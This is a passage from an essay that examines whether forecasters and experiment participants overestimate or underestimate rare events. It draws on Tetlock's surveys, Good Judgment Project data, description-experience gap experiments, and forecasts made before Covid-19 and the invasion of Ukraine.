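| Outcome | Brier: specialists | Brier: others | Logarithmic: specialists | Logarithmic: others |
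|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war by 2022 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

This reversal occurs because whoever gives an event the lower probability always scores better if it doesn't happen and worse if it does. The real outcome is therefore weak evidence about who judged the risk better. On average, the specialists gave peace until 2022 an 89% chance, and the others gave it 82%. Peace lasted, which favours the specialists by only 89 to 82, or about 1.09 to 1. A war would have favoured the others by 18 to 11, or about 1.6 to 1.

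Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked specialists and superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median answer was 5%, according to a summary from the Harvard Kennedy School. The 1997 forecasts covered any use of nuclear weapons in combat, however few people it killed, so the two sets of forecasts are not directly comparable.

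### Small samples and a coarse scale

Tetlock added the long-range questions as a side project. The two surveys included only 15 proliferation specialists, and the 1997 survey only nine border specialists. Respondents classified themselves as specialists, in 1988 based on their careers and in 1997 based on what they had written. They had about a minute for each country. Tetlock and colleagues say the study is more useful for starting further research than for settling the argument over long-range forecasting.

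The choice of subjects also limits what the study can show about bias. The study included only subjects with a 25-year base rate of change between 5% and 25%. If the researchers judged this by what happened, they would have excluded any subject on which experts feared a change that never came, which is where overprediction would be most obvious. They would also have excluded subjects with unexpectedly frequent change, where underprediction would be most obvious. Nuclear war had a base rate of zero, so the calculations of average bias leave out its forecasts.

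The answer scale is a more basic problem. It was the same 11-point scale as in the main project, with no option between zero and 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. If those zeros stood for beliefs that averaged 2%, rounding them down lowered the overall average by 1.3 points. That is more than half of the two-point underprediction of border change, although answers rounded up to 10% would have offset some of it. Adding the 1.3 points back would make the overprediction of proliferation larger.

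Because of this rounding, the data cannot be used to test forecasts below 1%. A finer scale would not have solved the problem, because only 82 questions had a 25-year deadline. If every one of those events had a true probability of 1%, there would still be a 44% chance that none happened, so the sample is too small to show whether forecasts like the superforecasters' 0.38% are too high or too low.

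## The Good Judgment Project tournament, 2011 to 2015

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran one of them, the Good Judgment Project. Its forecasts were so much better than the other four teams' that IARPA stopped funding those teams after two years, according to Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*.

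The tournament avoided several weaknesses of Tetlock's earlier studies, in which experts had overpredicted change. Participants answered on a scale from 0% to 100%, revised their forecasts whenever they liked and regularly saw their scores. The tournament was also far larger than the earlier studies. According to Satopää's slide presentation *Bias, Information, Noise*, more than 20,000 people made over a million forecasts on over 500 questions. The questions included whether any country would announce its withdrawal from the eurozone, whether China would seize the Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, and whether Ebola would reach the European Union.

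IARPA avoided questions whose answers seemed nearly certain, and in the first three years the average question stayed open for 114 days. The tournament therefore tested short-term forecasts of changes that informed people considered possible but uncertain.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project worked. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a bachelor's degree. Those who answered enough questions received $150 or $250 a year regardless of accuracy, but leaderboards displayed the best scores. After the first year, the researchers named the top 2% "superforecasters" and put these 60 people into five teams of 12. In the second year, the superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. *Evidence on good forecasting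 practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which would be very unlikely if they had just been lucky.

### Training against overpredicting change

The organisers expected people to overpredict change. In the first year, they randomly assigned some participants to "scenario training", a 45-minute module that taught them to imagine more possible futures but warned against "overpredicting change". Others received "probability training", which taught them to use reference classes and warned against neglecting base rates. Both groups were more accurate than untrained participants, and the organisers later merged the modules.

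The explicit warning can't account for the superforecasters' success. The researchers picked the first 60 superforecasters by taking the top five from each of 12 experimental groups. Only four of those groups had received scenario training, so 40 of the 60 qualified without it.

Some participants reached the same advice on their own. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, an account by a member of the project, includes the tip that favouring the status quo was enough to beat most other forecasters. Many questions were about possibilities prominent in the news, such as whether Marine Le Pen would drop out of the French presidential race. News coverage makes it easy to imagine such changes and therefore to overestimate their probability.

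### Separating bias from noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the participants overpredicted change. They selected yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days and recoded them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. They then used a statistical model to divide the forecasters' errors into bias, noise and lack of information.

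They explain these terms with an example in which a forecaster predicts the chance that two flips of a fair coin both land heads. If she knows nothing about the flips, she should say 25%. If she learns the first result, she should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. Her forecasts now vary but still average 25%, and the variation reflects information because it tracks the outcome.

If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 60% or 0% instead. These forecasts average 30%, and the extra five points are bias. If she sees an unrelated coin flip and mistakes it for the first one, she will say 50% or 0%, but the variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

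For a real event, the model adds up everything that pushes towards a change and subtracts everything that pushes against it. The change happens if the total is above zero. Across questions, the total follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1. The share of questions on which change happens is therefore Φ(μ), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of this total, which the researchers call Z. Three numbers describe the readings of a group of forecasters:

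- Bias (b) is how far their average reading lies above μ.
- Information (γ) is how closely their readings track the true total, from 0 for ignorance to 1 for omniscience.
- Noise (δ) is the variance in their readings that has nothing to do with the outcome.

The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. A forecaster therefore treats her reading as a genuine part of the total and thinks that the part she can't see varies around zero with variance 1 − γ. The probability she gives is

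Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

This is the chance that her reading plus the unseen part is above zero. To find a group's average forecast, we can add the two parts together. The readings have mean μ + b and variance γ + δ, and the unseen part has mean zero and variance 1 − γ. Their sum has mean μ + b and variance 1 + δ, because the two γ terms cancel. The average forecast is therefore

Φ((μ + b) / √(1 + δ))

Information doesn't appear in the formula. It helps forecasters tell likely changes from unlikely ones, but it has no effect on their average.

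### Results 30 days before the answer

Satopää and colleagues focused on forecasts made 30 days before a question was settled. They estimated that change happened in about 19% of cases. Untrained individuals had an upward bias of 0.36 to 0.51, depending on the group they were compared with, which determined the questions used. Superforecasters had an estimated bias of −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.12, so they may have had no bias.

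The next table converts the estimates from the direct comparison between untrained individuals and superforecasters into average forecasts. That comparison covers 140 questions and has an outcome mean (μ) of −0.84. The second and third rows show hypothetical groups, each with only one of the untrained individuals' two faults.

| Forecasters | Bias | Noise | Average forecast of change |
|---|---|---|---|
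| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 1.02 | 37% |
| Same noise, no bias | 0 | 1.02 | 28% |
| Same bias, no noise | 0.36 | 0 | 32% |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.28 | 21% |
| No bias or noise (the true rate) | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Noise alone can make people overpredict uncommon change. Forecasters with no bias but as much noise as the untrained group would give change an average of 28%, eight points too high. Like stray answers, noise pulls the average towards the middle of the scale, and its proportional effect is larger for rarer events. If the model held for changes with a true rate of 1%, unbiased forecasters with the untrained group's noise would average about 5%, and those with the superforecasters' noise about 2%. But nobody has tested the model on such rare events, and the effect applies to averages rather than medians.

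Noise also explains how superforecasters can have a slightly negative bias and still average just above the true rate. Without noise, their average forecast would have been 18%.

The averages in the table are approximate because they come from a fitted model that doesn't match the data perfectly. The same estimates imply Brier scores of about 0.24 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, but the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that some of the noise the model estimates could be systematic error that it fails to capture.

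If change happened on 20% of the questions, a rule of always predicting no change would have scored 0.20, and a rule of always giving change a 20% chance would have scored 0.16. No one who gave the same forecast on every question could have done better than 0.16. Untrained individuals barely beat the first rule and lost to the second. Superforecasters easily beat both, which they could not have done just by leaning towards the status quo. In the model, about half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals comes from lower noise, a third from lower bias and the rest from better information.

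Training hardly changed the bias, which was 0.46 among people working alone without training and 0.45 among those with it. It improved accuracy mainly by making forecasts less erratic. Working in teams reduced the bias more, from 0.51 to 0.44 among untrained people and from 0.42 to 0.31 among trained ones. Telling people about base rates therefore seems to do little to reduce overprediction of change, perhaps because they must still find a suitable reference class for each question.

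The bias may not be specific to change. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a later paper by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues on ways to combine forecasts, found that individual forecasts tended to be too close to 50%. That habit would make people overpredict change when it happens only a fifth of the time, and underpredict it when it is more likely than not. An uncertain expert who spreads her probability evenly over Tetlock's three options makes a similar mistake. The tournament data therefore show that ordinary forecasters gave uncommon changes too much probability, but not that they were especially drawn to predicting change.

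### The last ten days

Sixty days before questions were settled, superforecasters' average forecast of change was above the base rate. In the last ten days, it fell below the base rate, while the average for regular teams did not. These ten days were the only period in which superforecasters were more biased than regular teams.

Satopää and colleagues suspect that some superforecasters were trying too hard to win. Honest forecasts get the best Brier scores on average, but exaggerated ones can improve a forecaster's chance of coming first. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of ten events has a 5% chance. If she says 0.5% instead, her penalty for each event that doesn't happen falls from 0.0025 to 0.000025. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten happens, and she then beats an equally well-informed rival who said 5%. If one does happen, her penalty for it is 0.99 instead of 0.90, which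 outweighs her gains on the other nine. Her score is worse on average, but she may still take the gamble if she cares only about first place.

The outcomes only weakly support this explanation. Of the events that superforecasters gave an average probability below 5% five days before the end, 1% happened. For trained regular teams, the figure was zero. But a 1% rate is not too high for forecasts below 5%, unless most of them were well below 1%. It also represents only one or two events, since the comparison covered 140 questions.

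The researchers counted days back from when a question was settled, which may have produced part of the dip, because a change can settle a question long before its deadline. Suppose that 100 questions are each open for 120 days, with a 20% chance that change arrives in that time, at a steady rate and without warning. On the 80 questions where nothing changes, only ten days remain at the ten-day mark, so the correct forecast is about 2%. On the others, more time may remain before the deadline, and the correct forecast can be as high as 20%. A perfect forecaster would average about 4% at the ten-day mark, even though almost a fifth of the questions ended in change.

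This example exaggerates the effect, because many real changes give some warning and some questions concern fixed dates, such as elections. But it shows that superforecasters' forecasts could fall below the base rate near the end without favoring the status quo too much. The same problem affects the 30-day results. In the example, a perfect forecaster would average about 7% at 30 days, even though change happened on 15% of the questions that lasted long enough to count. Superforecasters who matched the base rate at 30 days may therefore have given change slightly too much probability.

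### Do tournament forecasters lean towards the status quo?

Moore and colleagues examined 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions from the first three years. They compared forecasters' confidence in the outcome they considered most likely with how often that outcome occurred. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and were right 63.3% of the time. This overconfidence of about two percentage points is much smaller than the 12 points Tetlock had found among political experts.

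That result is compatible with a large overprediction of change. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, of which 20 end in change. On 70 of them she gives change a 20% chance, and it happens on seven. On the other 30 she gives it a 70% chance, and it happens on 13. Her average confidence in the likelier outcome is 77%, and she is right 76% of the time, so she looks almost perfectly calibrated. But she gives change an average probability of 35%, when it happens only 20% of the time. Her overconfidence when she predicts change nearly cancels out her underconfidence when she predicts the status quo.

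Forecasters in Moore and colleagues' study were overconfident when they were most certain. They claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of forecasts and were right in only 84% of those. When they were 95% confident, they were right 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts were least reliable when people made them soon after a question opened. Since change was uncommon, people were probably predicting no change in many of the forecasts they were certain about. If these failed about as often as the other certain forecasts, forecasters who overpredicted change on average also underpredicted the changes they had ruled out.

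This may not apply to superforecasters, because Moore and colleagues excluded the forecasts they made in the second and third years. Events that superforecasters rated below 5% shortly before a question closed rarely happened. But that result uses the group's average forecast near the end, whereas the 84% comes from individual forecasts made throughout the life of a question. The reliability of a near-zero forecast depends heavily on who makes it and when.

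Early data from Metaculus, another forecasting platform, suggest that high probabilities should be trusted less than low ones. Its *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) discusses why "sure things" on the site failed more often than very unlikely events happened. A seemingly certain event can fail in more ways than forecasters can easily think of, while an unlikely event can usually happen in only one or a few. Question wording may also contribute, because questions often specify several conditions that must all be met in order to avoid disputes. Such detail can make an event seem more likely than it is, as with the Californian dam collapse.

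This argument supports low forecasts for narrowly defined changes, such as one country leaving the eurozone by a certain date. It is much weaker for broad outcomes, such as border change, that could happen in many ways.

Superforecasters leaned more towards the status quo than other people did. Their average forecast of change was about 21%, compared with 37% for untrained individuals. This lean would be excessive only if change happened more often than they forecast, and at 30 days their average almost matched the true rate. With the other estimates held fixed, their average would be 16% or 26% at the ends of the interval for their bias, so they may have modestly underpredicted or overpredicted change. The data give no reason to raise superforecasters' probabilities of ordinary short-term changes by a large factor.

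It is less clear whether superforecasters would adapt to a period of faster change. The researchers selected them for accuracy on questions where the status quo usually held, which rewarded people who tended to expect little change, and then tested them on more questions from the same source. The superforecasters could tell likely changes from unlikely ones, so they did not just predict "no change" every time. But if half the questions had suddenly begun to end in change, the habits that made them successful might have made them too slow to adjust. Their forecasts of AI progress are a better test of this.

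### What 180-day questions can show

The 180-day limit matters because small risks compound. An independent 1% risk in each half-year becomes 39% over 25 years. In a tournament, a forecaster who rounds that 1% down to zero adds only 0.0001 to her expected Brier score, but forecasting zero for the 25-year question adds about 0.16. She can therefore dismiss small risks for years with little effect on her tournament score and still be badly wrong about longer periods.

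Short questions also let forecasters find out within months whether they had been right and use the result on similar questions. Kokotajlo cautions that the tournament does not directly show how predictable more distant events are, or whether reference classes work as well for advanced AI as for geopolitics. He still thinks its best practices are general skills worth imitating, because people who did well on some of its varied questions also tended to do well on others.

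Like Tetlock's 25-year surveys, the tournament was too small to test a probability as low as the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI. Even if all 500 or so questions had concerned events with that probability, only about two of the events would have happened.

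## Laboratory experiments on rare events

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can set the true probability of an event. Nobody knows that probability in a forecasting tournament, so researchers need many questions to detect a bias. Laboratory experiments are a major source of the claim that people treat rare events as rarer than they are, but most of them study choices between gambles, not forecasts.

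Participants can learn about a gamble in two ways. In a decision from description, a participant reads the odds, such as "a 10% chance of losing 32 points, otherwise nothing", and chooses between that gamble and a certain loss of 3 points. In a decision from experience, she sees two unmarked buttons. Each press shows an outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble, and she uses these outcomes to work out which button is better. People often choose differently in the two conditions, and researchers call this difference the description-experience gap.

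### Reading the odds or sampling them

Hertwig and colleagues gave such gambles to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read the odds, and the other half could press the buttons as often as they liked before making one choice for real money, at two cents a point. Each student got three of the six problems, so each percentage in the table comes from 25 people.

| Gamble | Alternative | Rare outcome | Took the gamble: description | Took the gamble: experience |
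|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 for certain | losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 for certain | losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

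In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. They took the gamble more often than the students who read the odds when the rare outcome was bad, and less often when it was good. The average difference was 36 percentage points.

Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback‐based decisions and their limited correspondence to description‐based decisions*, had already found a similar pattern in a task where every press counted towards participants' earnings. Over 400 rounds, participants chose a 10% chance of winning 32 over a certain gain of 3 only 28% of the time. But 60% of the time, they risked a 10% chance of losing 32 to avoid a certain loss of 3. On the problem in the table's first row, 63% took the gamble, compared with only 20% in a 1979 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose participants read the odds.

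### How small samples hide rare events

The students in Haifa typically pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times for each button. Samples this small can make people neglect rare events even if they reason correctly about what they have seen.

If an event has a 10% chance on each draw, a person who makes 15 draws has a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of never seeing it and a 34% chance of seeing it exactly once. The expected number is 1.5, so 55% of people see the event less often than its true rate. The next table shows the same calculation for other cases. "Too rarely" includes people who never see the event.

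| True chance | Draws | Never see it | See it too rarely | See it at the true rate | See it too often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 48% | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| 10% | 15 | 21% | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| 10% | 20 | 12% | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| 1% | 15 | 86% | 86% | 0% | 14% |

Even with small samples, the average frequency that people observe equals the true chance in every row, because those who see the event too often offset those who see it too rarely. But when the event is rare enough, most people never see it. In the last row, if everyone reported the frequency they had observed, the median answer would be zero and the mean would be 1%. The few people who had seen the event would answer 7% or more.

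In the experiment, 78% of the students who sampled the options saw the rare outcome less often than its true rate would predict, and this affected their choices. When the rare outcome was good, 23% of those who had seen it too rarely chose the option that offered it, compared with 58% of the others. When the rare outcome was bad, 92% of those who had seen it too rarely accepted the risk, compared with 50% of the others.

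Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. When participants could decide how much to sample, they typically drew 20 times in total, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. The average gap was about 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure, much smaller than the 36 points in Haifa. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, but only about 7.5 when both options were gambles, perhaps because people neglected rare outcomes in both. The smaller figure may be more relevant to catastrophes, since governments can rarely choose an option without any risk.

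### When the sample is accurate

Small samples don't fully explain the gap, because it usually remains when people see the rare event at close to its true rate. Wulff and colleagues picked out cases where the observed frequency was within a tenth of the true probability, so between 9% and 11% for a 10% event. Six problems had enough of these cases to analyse, and a gap remained in five. In experiments that used larger or more representative samples to reduce sampling error, the gap ranged from 3.5 to 26 points and averaged about 15. In Barron and Ursino (2013), *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, people chose as if rare events were less likely than they are, even after they had seen every outcome in the set.

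But a gap doesn't prove that people give rare events too little weight. If people who read about a 10% chance act as if it were 20%, and people who have observed it act as if it were 13%, the two groups will choose differently even though both give the event too much weight. Wulff and colleagues reviewed analyses that estimated the weights people give to the frequencies they have observed. Twelve found too little weight on rare events and 17 found too much, though in three of those 17 the excess was smaller than for described events. The methods varied widely, and Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023) show that learning and memory can distort such estimates.

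The usual summary of the field is still that people underweight rare events, as in *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*. This describes well how people respond to an event's true probability when they have seen only a few outcomes. There is much weaker evidence that people underweight rare events when their sample reflects the true probabilities.

Reliance on recent outcomes may explain some of the remaining gap, since rare events are less likely to have happened recently and so tend to be neglected. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half. But Wulff and colleagues found this effect only when participants chose when to stop sampling. They suspect that people stop after certain striking outcomes, so forgetting is probably not the main cause.

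The gap may depend on how people learn from experience. An exploratory analysis in *The Experience-Experience Gap* compares two experience-based tasks. In the task that let people learn the full range of outcomes and how often each occurred, they preferred options with rare large gains, as people usually do when they read the odds. In the other, they had to learn while choosing, and this preference disappeared or reversed. A forecaster with good historical data may therefore behave more like someone who has read the odds than like someone who has seen only a few outcomes.

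### Overestimating a loss and still risking it

Unlike most of these experiments, Barron and Yechiam's asked people how likely they thought the rare event was. Their 24 participants chose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. From round 51, participants also estimated the chance that the large loss would come up next. They overestimated this chance, at 27% on average, but usually took the gamble. At 27%, the gamble has an expected loss of 5.4 points, so they seemed to be choosing the worse option by their own estimates.

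Fifteen of the 24 participants individually overestimated the chance of the loss and still took the gamble more often than not, so the result did not come just from averaging cautious people with reckless ones. The same thing happened with good outcomes. When the gamble offered a 15% chance of winning 18 points, participants put the chance at 21%, but in the second half of the experiment they chose it over a certain 2.7 points only 23% of the time.

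Recent events also affected estimates and choices differently. Just after a large loss, participants thought another was less likely (18%, compared with 28% after other rounds), yet they became more cautious. Barron and Yechiam found a similar contrast outside the laboratory. In 2002, they surveyed Israeli students after a 700-day period with suicide bombings on 71 days. Students asked about their behaviour said they were more cautious the day after a deadly attack than after a day without one. Another group, asked about probability, thought a new attack was less likely the day after an attack. Attacks were actually almost twice as common on those days, though this difference could be due to chance.

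Szollosi and colleagues repeated the gambling task and found that people's choices mostly made sense given their beliefs. About three-quarters of participants changed their estimates as if the losses followed a pattern, although the losses were random. Suppose a participant thinks she can predict when the loss will come. On 80 of 100 rounds, she estimates its chance at 10% and gambles, because an expected loss of 2 points is better than a certain loss of 3. On the other 20 rounds, she estimates its chance at 90% and takes the certain loss. Her estimates average 26% and she gambles 80% of the time, which nearly matches Barron and Yechiam's results, even though each choice is sensible given her estimate for that round.

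Participants' memories were also more accurate than their estimates. After 120 rounds with 18 large losses, they recalled about 15 on average. Their error came from turning this experience into a probability for the next round, not from remembering too many losses. Paying them for accurate estimates made the error smaller.

Forecasts resemble the estimates in these experiments more than the choices. Officials in a government that spends little on preparing for a pandemic may still say that one is likely, and may even overestimate the probability. When researchers have asked people to estimate familiar risks, the average answers have often been far too high. Barron and Yechiam cite a survey in which teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6%, when the true figure was 0.04%, and another in which Americans thought that 38% of smokers would get lung cancer, when the true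 figure was between 6% and 13%. A few extreme answers may have inflated these averages, but the surveys do not suggest that people generally underestimate the probability of rare events.

### Why described risks get too much weight

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes how people choose when they know the odds. In the theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. This weight is too high for rare outcomes and too low for common ones. This can explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets, because she gives too much weight to both a rare disaster and a rare prize.

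One common formula for the weight of an outcome with probability p is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) uses this formula with typical values from an earlier experiment, δ = 0.77 and γ = 0.44, which give a 10% chance a weight of 23% and a 1% chance a weight of 9%. If people value points in proportion to their number, a 10% chance of losing 32 points feels like a loss of about 7, so they would rather lose 3 for certain. Most of the students in Haifa who read the odds made that choice.

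These weights aren't beliefs either, so prospect theory doesn't show that forecasts of rare events are too high.

But the cause of the excess weight might also affect forecasts. *Cognitive uncertainty* describes the view that people find probabilities hard to work with, so they treat different probabilities partly alike and their responses move towards an intermediate value. If that is right, people who find it hard to judge whether a risk is 1% or 5% will tend to give answers that are too high. This would fit individual tournament forecasts, which tend to be too close to 50%. If people instead give rare losses extra weight because they dislike them so much, that need not affect their forecasts.

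### Catastrophes that have never happened

People know about a catastrophe that has never happened only from descriptions, but they have also lived through many years without it. The experiments suggest that people tend to give rare events too much weight when they learn about them from descriptions and too little after uneventful experience, so it isn't obvious which effect should dominate.

People also learn about some everyday risks from both statistics and experience. Hertwig and colleagues discuss a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents and doctors both read this figure, but a doctor who has vaccinated 2,000 children has an 87% chance of never having seen such a seizure. The researchers suggest that doctors may therefore worry less about the risk than parents do.

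According to the argument from lack of experience, people do the same with global catastrophes and so underestimate the risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual risk of some catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, which averages to 0.55%. She then lives through 40 years without it. The chance of that is 67% if the annual risk is 1%, and 96% if it is 0.1%. By Bayes' theorem, she should now give the higher risk a 41% chance, which lowers her average to 0.47%. Forty years without the catastrophe are therefore only weak evidence of safety. If she relied on the frequency she had observed, as participants with small samples often seem to do, she would estimate the risk at zero.

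Combining people's judgments corrects this mistake more easily in the laboratory than outside it. If 100 participants each draw seven times from a gamble with a 10% event, the group will see the event about 70 times, so their average estimate will be close to the truth. But everyone who has lived through the same 40 years has seen the same absence of global catastrophe, so asking more people adds no new observations. Forecasters can look further back in history, but they will still find no cases of an unprecedented event.

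This argument has weaknesses as an account of what forecasters say. Most laboratory participants who miss a rare outcome don't know it exists, whereas people who forecast a catastrophe know what they are forecasting. In one study that Wulff and colleagues review, participants sampled the outcomes and then saw a list of every possible outcome, including any they had missed. They gave rare outcomes too much weight, but less than people who had read the odds did.

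People can also expect an event more after a quiet period. In Szollosi and colleagues' experiments, average estimates of the loss were low just after it occurred and rose as rounds passed without it. About half of the participants eventually lowered their estimates again. Forecasts of a disaster might therefore rise for a while after the last one, then fall if the gap becomes very long. But the experiments provide little evidence about events with no precedent, because they lasted only 120 rounds and participants had already seen the loss happen.

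It also matters whether a description includes the odds. In prospect theory, people already know them, but a warning about a new kind of catastrophe often describes how it could happen without giving a probability. Readers have to estimate the probability themselves, and a detailed scenario may lead them to overestimate it, as it did for Tetlock's experts on Canada.

People are therefore most likely to overestimate the probability of a rare event when they have just considered a vivid scenario and have no reference class to compare it with. They are most likely to underestimate it when they rely on their own memories or treat the absence of past cases as proof of safety. People who decide every day whether to take a precaution, and nearly always find it was unnecessary, may neglect the danger whatever probability they would give it. A careful forecaster who uses both historical data and expert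 arguments could make either error.

The experiments can't show how large these errors would be for a real catastrophe. In *The future of decisions from experience*, Olschewski et al. (2023) call the standard task, where people repeatedly choose between two options and get numerical feedback, a simplification. In Haifa, the largest possible prize or loss on a problem was worth 64 cents, the odds never changed, and participants could sample again within seconds. Wulff and colleagues found no sign that paying people according to their choices changed the size of the gap, but these payments are tiny compared with the stakes in a catastrophe.

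Probabilities are an even bigger obstacle. The rarest outcome in the Haifa experiment had a 2.5% chance, and according to *Individual utilities of life satisfaction*, nobody has measured decision weights for probabilities below 1%. If the formula for decision weights still held for a one-in-a-million risk, people would typically give that risk about 2,000 times too much weight, and the most extreme participant in the earlier experiment would give it about 30,000 times too much.

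## Forecasts made before the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine

Dated forecasts exist from the weeks before Covid-19 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine became obvious. They show how quickly forecasters reacted as evidence built up. Unlike laboratory gambles, these events had large stakes and no fixed odds.

### Covid-19

Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) opened on 28 January, when the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 2,798 cases. Forecasters on this public site divided their probability among five ranges for the WHO's total on 20 March, the highest being more than 200,000. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, put the same question to its superforecasters.

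On 20 February 2020, the superforecasters gave a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 COVID-19 cases by 20 March, according to Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). When they made this forecast, the WHO had counted about 76,000 cases, nearly all of them in China, where the outbreak was slowing. Two weeks later they saw no reason to change their minds, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. The total passed 200,000 on 19 March.

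The superforecasters were slow to adjust, and their later forecasts are easier to fault than the 3%. Their probability for the range from 100,000 to 200,000 cases peaked at 96% in early March. On 13 March it was still 86%, with 13% on the highest range, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). The WHO had reported 125,288 cases the day before, an increase of about 7,000 in a day. At 7,000 more cases a day, the total would have reached about 181,000 by 20 March. At the same daily growth rate, about 5.9%, it would have reached 198,000, and the daily increase had just risen from 5,000. Simple extrapolation therefore came close to the 200,000 threshold, so 13% was too low on the evidence available that day.

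The forecasters did expect cases to keep growing, but they were much too sure what the total would be on a particular day. That total also depended on how fast countries expanded testing. If the deadline had been 18 March, their 96% forecast would have looked excellent.

Other people made similar mistakes. On 21 February, Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) invited forecasts of the number of deaths by 1 June. The highest answer on offer was "more than 5,500", because whoever wrote the question saw no need to distinguish 6,000 deaths from 300,000. The death toll passed 5,500 on 15 March, eleven weeks before the deadline.

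In March, 18 epidemiologists forecast the number of US cases by a date later that month. Their average estimate was 20,000 and the actual number was 122,653, according to *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts*. Only three gave an 80% range that included the actual number. The median Metaculus forecast for cases in the Americas, made at about the same time, was also about six times too low. Nearly everyone underestimated how quickly US testing would expand, so these errors amount to roughly one shared mistake. Later comparisons of the two groups favoured the experts at first and then, with more data, Metaculus.

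Good Judgment's *Will coronavirus cause a US recession in 2020* (2020) reports that superforecasters also doubled their probability of a US recession, from 18% in January to 36% in March. That was still too low, because the recession had begun in February.

### The invasion of Ukraine

Forecasters had much more warning of the invasion than of the pandemic. On 3 December 2021, the *Washington Post* reported a US intelligence assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with 175,000 troops, according to Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*. A week later, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022* (2021) opened for forecasts. To count as an invasion, at least 50,000 Russian troops had to enter Ukraine, not including Crimea.

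Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade new Ukrainian territory in 2022. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the forecasts on five dates, and Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022) adds the figure for 31 January and a forecast from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2022), Clay Graubard, who ran a forecasting website, described how his own forecast changed. The last figure comes from Insight Prediction, a real-money market whose founder later apologised for its inaccuracy, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022).

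| Date | Metaculus | Other forecasts of an invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | |
| About 1 January | | Graubard 62% |
| 18 January | 52% | |
| 31 January to 1 February | 44% | Graubard 88% |
| 12 to 14 February | 65% | Graubard over 90%, Manifold 36% |
| 19 to 21 February | 75% | Graubard 99% |
| 22 to 23 February | 89% | Insight Prediction 78% |

Metaculus forecasters considered an invasion more likely than not for most of the five weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Manifold's forecast barely reached 50% before the invasion. Good Judgment's superforecasters moved from predicting peace to narrowly predicting war only in February, according to the Vox article *What we don't know about war and peace* (2022). The platforms used different deadlines and definitions, which may explain some of the differences between their forecasts.

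The rise in the Metaculus forecast does not prove that forecasters reacted too slowly. A forecast that starts at 35% has to climb 65 points if the event happens, however well forecasters use the evidence. If Russia had sent its troops home, the same forecast would have gradually fallen, and critics might have said the forecasters were slow to recognise a bluff.

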